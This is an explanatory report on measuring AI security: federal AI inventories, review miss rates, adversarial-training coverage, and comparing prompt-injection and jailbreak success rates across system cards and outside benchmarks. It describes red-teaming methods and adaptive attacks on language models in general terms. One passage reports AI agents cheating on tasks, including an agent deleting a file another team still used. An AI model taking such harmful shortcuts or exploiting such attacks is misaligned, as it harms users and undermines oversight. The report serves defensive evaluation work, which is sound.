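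Agencies listed 3,611 AI use cases for 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105 percent rise from 1,757 the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the growth at 69 percent, which implies about 2,140 use cases in 2024, so even the denominator for that year is uncertain.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register built from OMB's data file, counts 445 high-impact systems. For pre-deployment testing, the entries break down as follows:

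| Testing before deployment | Systems | Share of 445 |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 45 | 10% |
| In progress | 82 | 18% |
| Not stated | 318 | 71% |

Agencies could have tested anywhere from 10 to 82 percent of their riskiest AI systems, depending on how many in the "not stated" group were tested. Many of the 445 systems were still in development or in a pilot, and OMB did not require answers about them. AI Analytics mistakenly reports the 71 percent of systems without an answer as roughly seven in ten agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) accounts for 215 of the 445 systems, so how it fills in its forms can shift the total considerably.

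Brookings uses a better denominator, high-impact systems that agencies had deployed, and still finds that more than 85 percent lacked some of the required information about safeguards. But this figure includes systems missing only one item, such as information about an appeal process, so the share without testing may be much lower.

Reporting rules can change the rate considerably. By December 2024, agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of the AI uses that could affect people's rights or safety, according to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*. In the 2025 data, 37 of 445 high-impact systems, or 8 percent, had completed assessments. The definition of the high-risk category changed between the two inventories, but Brookings found that 85 percent of the previously flagged uses it could match stayed in that category. The rate more likely fell because so many entries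 were blank than because agencies had abandoned their assessments.

### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the VA filled in all nine safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others from deployed status back to development or into retirement. If those four lacked the required entries, moving them raised the VA's completion rate from 96 percent (90 ÷ 94) to 100 percent. This is a legitimate way to improve the rate, since the rule is meant to take systems without safeguards out of use.

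The Department of Energy also shrank its denominator, but by reclassifying the two deployed uses it had listed as high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. Both were Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and the new label may well be right for general office tools. But a reader who sees only the completion rate can't distinguish this from the VA's approach, so organisations should also report how many systems left the denominator and why.

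Self-reported answers can also be wrong or inconsistent. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, but NASA's inventory listed monitoring of that use as unfinished and its independent review as not completed. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, checked 20 agencies' inventories for fiscal year 2022 and found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

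More recent audits have found similar problems. The Small Business Administration was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact uses by April 2026, so it had no testing to report. The agency's inspector general has since called for better classification of such uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). At the US tax agency, another inspector general's audit found inconsistent records of data-quality checks on high-impact models (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*). A company can expect the same difficulties if the teams that own AI systems also classify them and report on their reviews.

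### How many flaws do reviews miss?

A high review rate is worth little if reviewers overlook most of the serious flaws. There is no established measure of this for AI, but GitLab, a company that makes tools for software developers, has one for its own code. GitLab's *Application Security* defines a "security review miss rate" for merge requests, which are proposed changes to a program:

miss rate = flawed changes that had a security review ÷ all flawed changes × 100

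A flawed change here is one that introduced a vulnerability into the program. If staff trace vulnerabilities to 100 changes and the security team had reviewed 20 of them, the miss rate is 20 percent. GitLab aims for a rate as close to zero as possible.

The formula has a weakness, because a team can lower its miss rate by doing less. Had it reviewed only 5 of the same 100 changes, the rate would be 5 percent, and with no reviews at all it would be a perfect zero. It makes more sense to divide by the flawed changes that reviewers actually saw:

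miss rate among reviewed changes = flaws missed ÷ (flaws missed + flaws caught) × 100

GitLab already labels the changes in which a review prevented a vulnerability, so it has the data for this version. If its reviewers caught flaws in 60 changes and missed them in 20, they missed a quarter of the flawed changes. Reviewing less would no longer automatically improve the result.

Suppose the invented company's reviewers found serious flaws in 30 of the 128 AI systems before launch but missed serious flaws in another 20, which staff found later. The reviewers then missed 20 of the 50 systems with known serious flaws, a miss rate of 40 percent. To calculate this rate, the company has to separate flaws that existed at launch from those that a later change introduced. With ordinary software, it can usually check the old code. With a rented model, this may be impossible because the supplier may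 have withdrawn the version that the reviewers tested.

A miss rate also includes only the flaws that somebody eventually finds, so a company that never looks for problems after launch will appear to have excellent reviewers. Microsoft describes a Copilot flaw that might never have been counted as a miss if outside researchers hadn't discovered it. Attackers could use Copilot to open files without leaving a trace in the standard audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million entries in a separate set of logs and found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

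Companies can reduce this problem by retesting a random sample of approved systems. A second team that has not seen the original findings tests each system as the first team approved it. If the second team found serious flaws in 5 of 20 systems, the company could estimate that about a quarter of its approvals were unsound. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 10 to 50 percent, but the company would have an estimate before an attack exposed the flaws.

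## What does adversarial-training coverage measure?

When a review finds that small changes to an input can fool a model, the company can retrain the model to resist them. Adversarial training does this by training the model on misleading inputs paired with the correct answers. In its simplest form, the coverage rate is the share of models that have had this training. The effect on each model can range from almost nothing to a large improvement.

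### How the training works

Take a fraud classifier, a model that reads the details of a card payment and estimates the probability of fraud. In ordinary training, developers give it past payments with the correct label, "fraud" or "genuine", and adjust its parameters to reduce its loss, a number that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. Adversarial training adds a search for the worst case:

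1. Take a past payment and its correct label.
2. Among the changes that a criminal could plausibly make, such as a slightly smaller amount or a different time of day, find the one that increases the loss most.
3. Adjust the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed payment, keeping the correct label.
4. Repeat with other payments, searching afresh each time because the model's weak points move as it learns.

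Suppose the classifier gives a fraudulent payment of $900 an 80 percent probability of fraud. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, here −ln 0.80, or about 0.22. If the criminal instead charged $850 two hours earlier, the classifier might assign a probability of only 30 percent, and the loss would rise to about 1.20. Step 3 trains the classifier to label the altered payment as fraud too.

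For an image classifier, the changes are small adjustments to the pixels. Developers can't try every combination, so they calculate which direction of change raises the loss fastest, take a small step that way and repeat, keeping the total change within a fixed limit.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the whole procedure as one problem:

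min over θ of E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

- θ stands for the model's parameters.
- x is an input and y is its correct label.
- δ is a change to the input, and S is the set of allowed changes.
- L is the loss.
- E is the average over the data that the model will meet.

The attacker solves the inner part, "max", by finding the most damaging change, and the developer solves the outer part, "min", by finding parameters that keep the damage low. If the result is close to zero, almost no change within S can fool the model. Developers have to choose S before they start, and the formula gives no assurance about changes outside it. For images, they usually limit how far each pixel may move. For payments, S should contain whatever a criminal can change at a reasonable cost, which is much harder to write down. A company's claim that it has "adversarially trained" a model therefore means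 little unless the company also describes S.

### Language models

Words can't be changed imperceptibly as pixels can, so developers of language models use attack prompts instead of altered images. Red teamers or automated tools find prompts that make the model misbehave, and the developers train it to respond properly to them. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) describes this process for the Gemini 2.5 models. An automated red-teaming system generated prompt injections that targeted sensitive information, and developers trained Gemini to ignore them and carry out the user's original request.

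A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to recognise those attacks and little else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collections available for this training are so small that models quickly overfit to them. The team at OpenAI instead trained an attacking model, also called GPT-Red, alongside several defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and the defenders earned rewards for resisting the attack and finishing their task. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

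This arrangement resembles the formula, with GPT-Red working on the inner problem and the defenders on the outer one. The set S becomes a rule about what the attacker may edit, such as one search result or a few unprivileged files. But there are so many possible texts that even a strong attacker will not try most of them.

### What a company could count

"Coverage" could refer to models, attack types or training data. Suppose the invented company's 60 systems built on its own models each use a separate model, and the company has adversarially trained 15 of those models.

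| Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Share of models | Adversarially trained models ÷ models in scope | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% |
| Share of attack types | Attack types used in training ÷ attack types on a chosen list | 2 ÷ 8 = 25% |
| Share of training data | Adversarial examples ÷ all training examples | 50,000 ÷ 200,000 = 25% |

"25 percent coverage" could mean any of these. Even the share of models depends on the denominator. The 15 models are 25 percent of the company's own 60, but they run only 9 percent of the 160 systems in its inventory and 6 percent of the 240 that its scan found.

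The company could also calculate coverage for only the models that outsiders can attack through their inputs. Training is less urgent for a model that forecasts demand from the company's own sales records than for one that reads customers' documents. If 20 of the 60 models take input from outsiders, and 12 of those 20 have had the training, coverage of the exposed models is 60 percent. If the company had chosen its 15 models because they were easy to retrain, and only 3 of them were exposed, coverage of the exposed models would be 15 percent, although overall coverage would still be 25 percent.

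The share of attack types covered depends on who writes the list. NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the model's life and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, so a company could draw a few broad categories from it or many narrow ones. Adversarial training wouldn't prevent some of the listed attacks, because training a model on misleading inputs doesn't stop someone from using its answers to copy it. It also doesn't fix faulty access control, which worried practitioners more in the 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues.

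The share of training data is the least useful of the three because nobody has established what the right share is. Sengphanith, Marez and Parameswaran ran experiments in *Practical considerations for adversarial training* (2024) to find what ratio of original to adversarial examples makes the training effective, and whether the answer depends on the model's complexity. In the method of Mądry and colleagues, developers replace every training input with its altered version, so the share is always 100 percent, even if the alterations are too weak to teach the model anything.

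### Who counts the rented models?

The invented company can't adversarially train most of the models behind its other 100 systems, because they belong to suppliers. If it leaves these systems out, the figure covers only the 60 whose models it can train, but counting them as untrained may overlook work the suppliers have already done.

Suppose the suppliers of 70 of these systems publish evidence that they trained the model against prompt injection, while the suppliers of the other 30 publish nothing. If the company counts the 70 as covered, its coverage rises from 9 percent to 53 percent (85 of 160 systems), although its own staff have trained no more models. Reporting the groups separately would be clearer: 15 systems whose models the company trained, 70 that rely on a supplier's statement, and 75 with no training or no information.

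Only the supplier knows what the training included, but the company knows which version it rents and what tools it has connected. Both are needed to judge coverage, because the training may not match the company's use. For example, a supplier may have trained its model against injections hidden in web pages, while the company uses it to read invoices. It can also be hard to establish which versions received the training. Wallace and colleagues write that OpenAI has used its automated red-teaming models to train every production model "since GPT-5.2", whereas OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post about the same work, gives GPT-5.3. A customer still running GPT-5.2 couldn't tell from these statements whether its version had received this training.

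### Does the training protect models?

The best long-running evidence comes from image classifiers. RobustBench is a public leaderboard that compares published defences under the same attacks. Its best-known test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered photographs the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter them.

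| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model with no defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' model | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| First place on the leaderboard | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ClusTR, a defence from 2020 | 91.03% | 0.0% |

Adversarial training works here. The attack succeeds on every photograph when a model has no defence, but the leading model withstands it on almost three-quarters of them. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that model, from 2024, first. An attacker can still make it mislabel about one photograph in five that it would otherwise get right, using changes a person would barely notice.

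Differences in how well defences work matter just as much for a coverage rate. Four of the 98 published defences on the leaderboard keep less than 2 percent accuracy under attack. Some, such as ClusTR, use training methods other than adversarial training, but a company that defines coverage loosely could count models with any defence on the list as covered. Its coverage rate would then be the same whether its models withstood 74 percent of attacks or none.

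### Attacks outside the training

An attack can be new to a model in two ways. The attacker may use a new method to find a change to the input within the limits that the developers trained for, or may make a kind of change that the developers never considered. Adversarial training protects much better against new methods than against new kinds of change.

Mądry and colleagues found that models trained against one strong attack method also resisted a wide range of others. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) compares adversarially trained models with purification, a defence that cleans the input before it reaches the model. When all attacks had the same limit on pixel changes, the trained models resisted different attacks better than purification did. When the attacker worked under a different kind of limit, the trained models protected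 well only against what they had trained on, and purification generalised better.

A model's robustness score can vary by more than 20 percentage points depending on how the tester limits the attacker's changes to an image. One kind of limit restricts every pixel to a tiny change, while others restrict the total change and so let the attacker alter a few pixels heavily. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten RobustBench models under several such limits and reports an average "worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points.

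Developers of language models report a similar limit. Google DeepMind's training lowered the success rate of prompt injections against Gemini, but the company warns that no model is completely immune and that determined attackers might still find new weaknesses. It says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

In OpenAI's more recent results, GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05 percent of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. On OpenAI's hardest test of such attacks, it fails a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. However, GPT-Red also supplied the attacks that GPT-5.6 trained on, so the 0.05 percent measures robustness to a familiar attacker in new scenarios. Wallace and colleagues themselves write that robustness "remains far from solved".

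Coverage also becomes outdated as new attacks emerge. In December 2025, OpenAI updated the agent in its Atlas browser with a newly adversarially trained model after its own red teaming found a new class of prompt injections. The old model would have counted as covered both before and after that discovery. Adam Gavish of Google's security team makes a similar point in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026), writing that indirect, or hidden, prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on".

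Some researchers are developing ways to update a model as new attacks appear, without retraining it from scratch. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) builds on adversarial training because developers can adapt it to new attacks more easily than other defences. A company that relied on such updates would need to put a date beside each model in its coverage figure and set a rule for when the training no longer counts.

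### When attackers adapt to the defence

A test with a fixed list of attacks can make a model look more secure than it is, because real attackers change their approach when the first attempt fails. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defences had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks, but the adaptive attackers beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time. Three of the 12 relied on training against attack examples, and they did no better than the rest. One of these three let through 2 percent of attacks in a fixed test and 96 percent in the adaptive one.

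Adversarial training can still be useful. Nasr and colleagues conclude from the work on images that it gives meaningful protection only when developers generate fresh attacks against the model during training, and only against the kinds of attack they generate. GPT-Red's training meets the first condition and a model trained once on a downloaded list of prompts does not, but both count equally toward a coverage rate.

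Adaptive testing also lowers some scores on RobustBench. One defence had a robust accuracy of 71.28 percent in the standard test, but only 64.20 percent after testers added attacks developed on a related model. This drop is far smaller than the drops Nasr and colleagues found, probably because the standard image test already includes several strong attacks and tightly limits how much the attacker can change each image.

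### What the training costs

Adversarial training makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary inputs. The Alan Turing Institute's guide *Adversarial Training Evaluation* puts the typical loss at 2 to 10 percentage points and says training takes 2 to 10 times as long, because developers have to generate new attacks for each batch of data. Mądry and colleagues found that a model needs to be considerably larger to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

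Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, argues that the accuracy lost to adversarial training is hard to see because research papers rarely report how accurate the model would have been without it. He compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary models of the same or a similar design and found average accuracy gaps of 3.5 to 17.5 points, depending on the test. When he included only pairs with the same design, the range was 4 to 14 points. He took the ordinary models' scores from published sources instead of training both models in each pair himself, so differences in training data may account for part of the gap.

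How much accuracy a defended model appears to lose depends on the model it is compared with. The leaderboard's top model is only about 1 point less accurate than the undefended model listed there, but almost 6 points less accurate than the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, which reaches 99.5 percent. The 1-point comparison is uneven, because the top model is much larger and also trained on 300 million artificial images. Bunzel points out that a company might accept a loss of 2 points as a kind of insurance premium, whereas a loss of 10 could make the model unusable. If a classifier sorts 100,000 customer photographs a day, each point of lost accuracy means 1,000 more mistakes a day, whether or not anyone attacks it.

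A company that sets a target of 100 percent coverage could therefore make some of its models worse for no benefit. Adversarial training would reduce the demand-forecasting model's accuracy to protect it from an attacker who may have no way to reach it.

Adversarial training seems to reduce normal performance less in language models. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, and Google DeepMind found no significant loss in Gemini's performance on normal tasks. One likely reason is that both companies trained their models to complete the user's task as well as to resist the attack, so a model could not do well in training by refusing everything.

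### Does anyone publish the figure?

Web searches in English and Chinese turn up no company that publishes its adversarial-training coverage. Developers publish test results instead. OpenAI reports how often a named model fails against particular attacks. Google's *Advancing AI safely and responsibly* says that automated red teaming has significantly increased Gemini's "protection rate" against indirect prompt injection, but gives neither the rate nor the share of Google's models that have had adversarial training. Tools for companies that deploy AI also measure test performance. IBM's *Adversarial robustness evaluation metric*, part of its AI governance software, scores a model on how well it refuses increasingly difficult attacks, regardless of how its developers trained it.

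Some companies may calculate coverage privately, but no published average exists for a board to compare its own figure with. A supplier or consultant who offers an "industry benchmark" should be able to show where it came from. The lack of a published average makes sense, because a large developer has a few main models and can describe each one, while most other companies rent the models that matter most to them.

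### What a board could learn from it

The coverage rate adds nothing to a good test as a measure of protection, because only a test shows whether the training worked. A model without adversarial training but with strict permissions may also be safer than an adversarially trained model that can send money.

The records behind the rate are more useful than the rate itself, because they show testers which attacks the model was trained on. A model should do well on those attacks, so a fair test uses others. The Alan Turing Institute recommends testing with such unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI once proposed a score for this purpose, called UAR, which compares a model's robustness to an attack with that of a model trained against the same attack. A score near 100 means that the two models are about equally robust to it.

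Training records can also help a company decide how to respond to a bad test result. Suppose the invented company tests its 20 exposed models with attacks that it kept out of training. Of the 12 adversarially trained models, 9 meet its standard and 3 fail. All 8 untrained models fail. From the test alone, the board learns that 11 models are too easy to fool. With the training records, it can also see that adversarial training is still an option for 8 of them, while the other 3 have already had it and may need narrower permissions or a human check on their decisions.

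## When can attack success rates be compared?

To find out whether adversarial training or any other defence works, a company has to attack the system and count the successes. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge marks as achieved in a test. People routinely use these rates to rank models or to show that a new version is safer than the last. Such comparisons make sense only if the testers counted in the same way and their judges were equally reliable, and often neither is true.

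### How a test produces the rate

A test of the invented company's refund chatbot could have four steps:

1. Testers choose the attack goals, such as obtaining a refund for an order that never existed. Suppose they choose 50.
2. They make several attempts at each goal, because the chatbot's answers vary. Ten attempts per goal make 500 in total.
3. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words or another language model.
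4. The testers combine the verdicts into one number.

Suppose the judge marks 15 attempts as successful, and they fall on 6 of the 50 goals. The company can then report either of two rates:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 15 ÷ 500 | 3% |
| Share of goals achieved at least once | 6 ÷ 50 | 12% |

The 3 percent rate is more relevant to an attacker who gets one try, and the 12 percent rate to one who can keep trying. Repairs also affect the two rates differently. If 10 of the 15 successes came from a single goal, fixing that flaw would cut the share of attempts that succeed from 3 to 1 percent, but the share of goals achieved only from 12 to 10 percent.

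Companies report attack success rates because these rates, unlike coverage rates, show how a system behaved under attack. A company can also repeat the test after each change to see whether the rate has moved. VentureBeat writes that prompt injection was for years "a known risk that no one quantified", so even an imperfect number is an improvement.

### Two conditions for a fair comparison

A rate from one test matters mainly as an estimate of the probability that attacks of a certain kind will succeed against the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) base their argument on this distinction between rate and probability in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a position paper presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. They set two conditions that together are enough to make a comparison meaningful.

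One condition for comparing two attack success rates is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare. In medicine, nobody would call a new treatment better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one. The other condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate must accurately measure the quantity it is meant to estimate. A larger sample reduces random variation but solves neither problem, because the testers would still be comparing the wrong things or making the same systematic mistakes.

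Most of the paper's examples are jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model comply with a request its developer wants it to refuse. Prompt-injection tests also need goals, attempts, a judge and a rule for combining results, so they can have the same problems.

### One attempt or hundreds

Even a very unreliable attack looks powerful if the attacker can repeat it often enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is:

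1 − (1 − p)^K

An attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time has about a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99^392). The same weakness would therefore produce a success rate of 1 percent in a test with one attempt per goal and about 98 percent in a test with 392.

A published comparison of two jailbreak methods reported success rates of 89 and 31 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, for the method with the higher rate, the researchers had collected 392 responses per prompt and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge to rule on. For the other method, the researchers generated only one response per prompt, and the judge ruled on that. The 89 percent method may still be better, but these figures don't show whether it is.

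Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how often repeated prompts succeed without a jailbreak. They took 160 prompts from an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods and gave them unmodified to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that study. In the earlier study, 31 percent of the unmodified prompts had succeeded with a single response. When the team collected 50 responses to each prompt, with the model set to vary its answers widely, at least one response succeeded for 83 percent of the prompts.

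The best method in the earlier study had reached 88 percent on the same model, and most of the others had stayed below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83 and 88 percent means little. But the result suggests that much of the apparent success of some elaborate methods comes from the number of tries. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83 percent result doesn't show how current models would do.

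The formula correctly converts a single-attempt rate into a many-attempt rate only if every goal is equally hard. Suppose two systems both have a single-attempt rate of 20 percent. In the first, 20 of 100 goals always succeed and the other 80 never do, so the rate is still 20 percent after 49 attempts. In the second, each goal has a 20 percent chance on every attempt, so the attacker will almost certainly have achieved all 100 after 49 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in their data. As they made a model's answers more random, the single-attempt rate stayed near 20 percent over most of the range, while the rate for 49 attempts rose.

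### Judges that make different mistakes

Suppose two testers agree on the goals and the number of attempts. Their rates can still differ because of the judge, which makes two kinds of error. It can miss a real success, or it can mark a failed attack as successful. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. If α is the true attack success rate, then for a test with one attempt per goal:

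expected reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that are equally easy to attack:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True attack success rate (α) | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

System A's measured attack success rate is 0.76 × 0.50 + 0.16 × 0.50 = 0.46, and system B's is 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.60. System B looks 14 percentage points worse, although attackers succeed equally often against both. The judge is right 80 percent of the time on each system, so a tester who checked only its overall accuracy would miss the problem.

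In practice, judges err differently on different models. Researchers found that Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a distinctive way of responding safely that their judges often misclassified as harmful. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking of models. In one set of results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24 percent for Claude Haiku and 40 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 percent for Haiku and 36 percent for Sonnet.

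A company can correct for such errors if it has people check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each system. Rearranging the formula gives:

α = (reported rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In the example, this returns the true 50 percent for both systems.

False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are in many recent tests. If the true rate is 0.1 percent and the judge has a TPR of 90 percent and an FPR of 1 percent, the expected reported rate is about 1.1 percent, and roughly nine in ten reported successes are false positives. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If errors are independent and each goal gets 200 attempts, a judge with the same FPR would report at least one success on 87 percent of the goals even if the system resisted every attack. At such low rates, a person should check every success the judge reports.

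### Goals that don't represent the threat

Even with a perfect judge, an attack success rate can mislead if the test prompts are badly chosen. The 160 prompts in the earlier jailbreak study were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. Of the ten prompts on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A model that answered all ten would have a 100 percent attack success rate in that category, mostly for answering prompts that weren't clear violations.

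For a company's own system, the opposite mistake may be more costly. If the refund chatbot's testers chose 45 goals about rude language and 5 about money, they could report a low success rate even if every attack aimed at money succeeded. Reporting separate results for the goals that could cause a serious loss would be better.

A result of zero also depends on the choice of attacks. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of an Anthropic coding agent in which the attack success rate was 0.00 percent over 720 runs. Heaton reports that an outside researcher's targeted attack later succeeded roughly 60 to 80 percent of the time in a small sample.

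Zero successful attacks in 720 runs puts an upper limit on the true success rate, but only for attacks like those tested. If the runs were independent, that rate would probably be below 0.4 percent. However, the testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each. If the ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the test contains little more than 72 separate observations, and the upper limit is closer to 4 percent. Neither limit applies to new kinds of attack or to attacks that adapt to the defence, as those of Nasr and colleagues did.

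### What the system cards report

Developers publish many of their attack success rates in system cards, documents that describe a new model and the tests it went through. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, gives different prompt-injection rates for different conditions. VentureBeat reports these four:

| Where the model worked | Attempts | Added safeguards | Attack success rate |
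|---|---|---|---|
| Coding environment | 200 | No | 0% |
| Graphical interface | 1 | No | 17.8% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | No | 78.6% |
| Graphical interface | 200 | Yes | 57.1% |

A supplier or a critic could accurately quote very different rates for this model, from 0 percent to 78.6 percent. The last two rows can be compared because they differ only in the safeguards, which lowered the rate by about 21 points. Even with the safeguards, an attacker could still achieve more than half of the goals. The coding and graphical results describe different uses of the same model, so they can help a company decide where to use it, but not whether it is safer than another model.

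On the graphical interface, 200 attempts achieved 78.6 percent of the goals. They would have achieved nearly all of them if each attempt had a 17.8 percent chance at every goal, so about a fifth of the goals resisted every attempt while others were easy to achieve. The 200-attempt rates without and with safeguards match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 goals, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three goals.

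Anthropic's later Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, resisted attacks far better. *Section 8*, an online summary of its card, gives a single-attempt success rate of 0.43 percent for computer use, compared with 17.8 percent for Opus 4.6. These rates can reasonably be compared because the same developer reports both for the same kind of task and number of attempts. They suggest that a single attempt is roughly forty times less likely to succeed against the newer model, but they don't show how well it would resist repeated attempts. If an attacker simply repeats the same attempts, the rate after 200 could be anywhere from 0.43 percent, if a few goals always succeed and the rest never do, to 58 percent, if all goals are equally hard. An attacker who learns from failures could do better still.

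These figures no longer describe Anthropic's best models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 is the company's most robust model to date on an outside benchmark for indirect prompt injection. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November and includes a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

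Comparing attack success rates across these cards to find a trend is risky because the tests change. Anthropic assessed the prompt-injection robustness of Claude Sonnet 5 partly with a new benchmark, so a lower rate than in an older card might reflect the test as well as the model. Comparisons with competitors need even more care. In the September card, Anthropic ran some of the tests on other developers' models itself but generally took the figures from those developers' publications or from public leaderboards, so two numbers in the same table can come from different testers.

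OpenAI reports robustness, the share of attacks that fail. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 percent against direct injections and 97.13 percent against indirect ones. Subtracting these from 100 gives attack success rates of 0.01 and 2.87 percent. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones, although the robustness scores differ by less than 3 percentage points. The indirect rate matters more for a company whose agent reads email or web pages.

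The figures of 2.87 percent for GPT-6 Sol and 0.43 percent for Mythos Preview don't show that GPT-6 Sol is worse. The developers chose different attacks and tasks, and the percentages alone don't show whether one test was harder. Even OpenAI's own figures may not be comparable. Against GPT-Red's direct injections, GPT-5.6 failed 0.05 percent of the time and GPT-6 Sol 0.01 percent, but this shows an improvement only if both models faced the same attacks.

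Web searches found no prompt-injection rate in a Google model card. The security vendor PromptArmor has tested Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on that model. PromptArmor promotes the benchmark for its high success rates, while a developer benefits from low ones. A high rate from the vendor and a low rate from the developer could both be correct, because each chose its own attacks.

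### Tests that one outside party runs

Models are easier to compare when one outside party gives them all the same test. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. News coverage focused on one benchmark, which tests how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that Gray Swan ran each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

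There is no attacker in this test. A low cheating rate means that an agent seldom takes harmful shortcuts of its own accord, which is useful to know before giving it permissions, but it isn't evidence that the agent resists prompt injection. Other benchmarks in the tracker do involve attackers. Two measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will get help with chemical or biological weapons, and another covers indirect prompt injection. Gray Swan's results for three models from November 2026 show how much the choice of benchmark matters:

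| Model | Chemical jailbreaks | Biological jailbreaks | Cheating on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, but the gaps between them vary. Gemini 4 Neon's rate is ten times GPT-6.2 Astra's for cheating, four times for chemical jailbreaks and about twice for biological ones. Models can be compared within a column, but comparing rates across a row would be meaningless because the denominators differ. The 0.8 percent is a share of task runs, while the 2.9 percent is a share of jailbreak attempts.

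Gray Swan also holds public contests in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Between 16 and 27 November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8 percent) succeeded. Success rates for individual models ranged from 0.3 percent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 percent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan counts every message from a participant as an attempt, so these rates shouldn't be compared with rates based on whole conversations or goals.

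The contest also shows how much success rates depend on the attacker. Participants made about 1,260 attempts each on average. If every attempt had a 2.8 percent chance of success, someone who tried that often would almost certainly have succeeded, yet only 1,179 participants, or 26 percent, broke any model. The 2.8 percent average combines very different success rates for skilled attackers and everyone else, although some participants probably gave up after a few messages.

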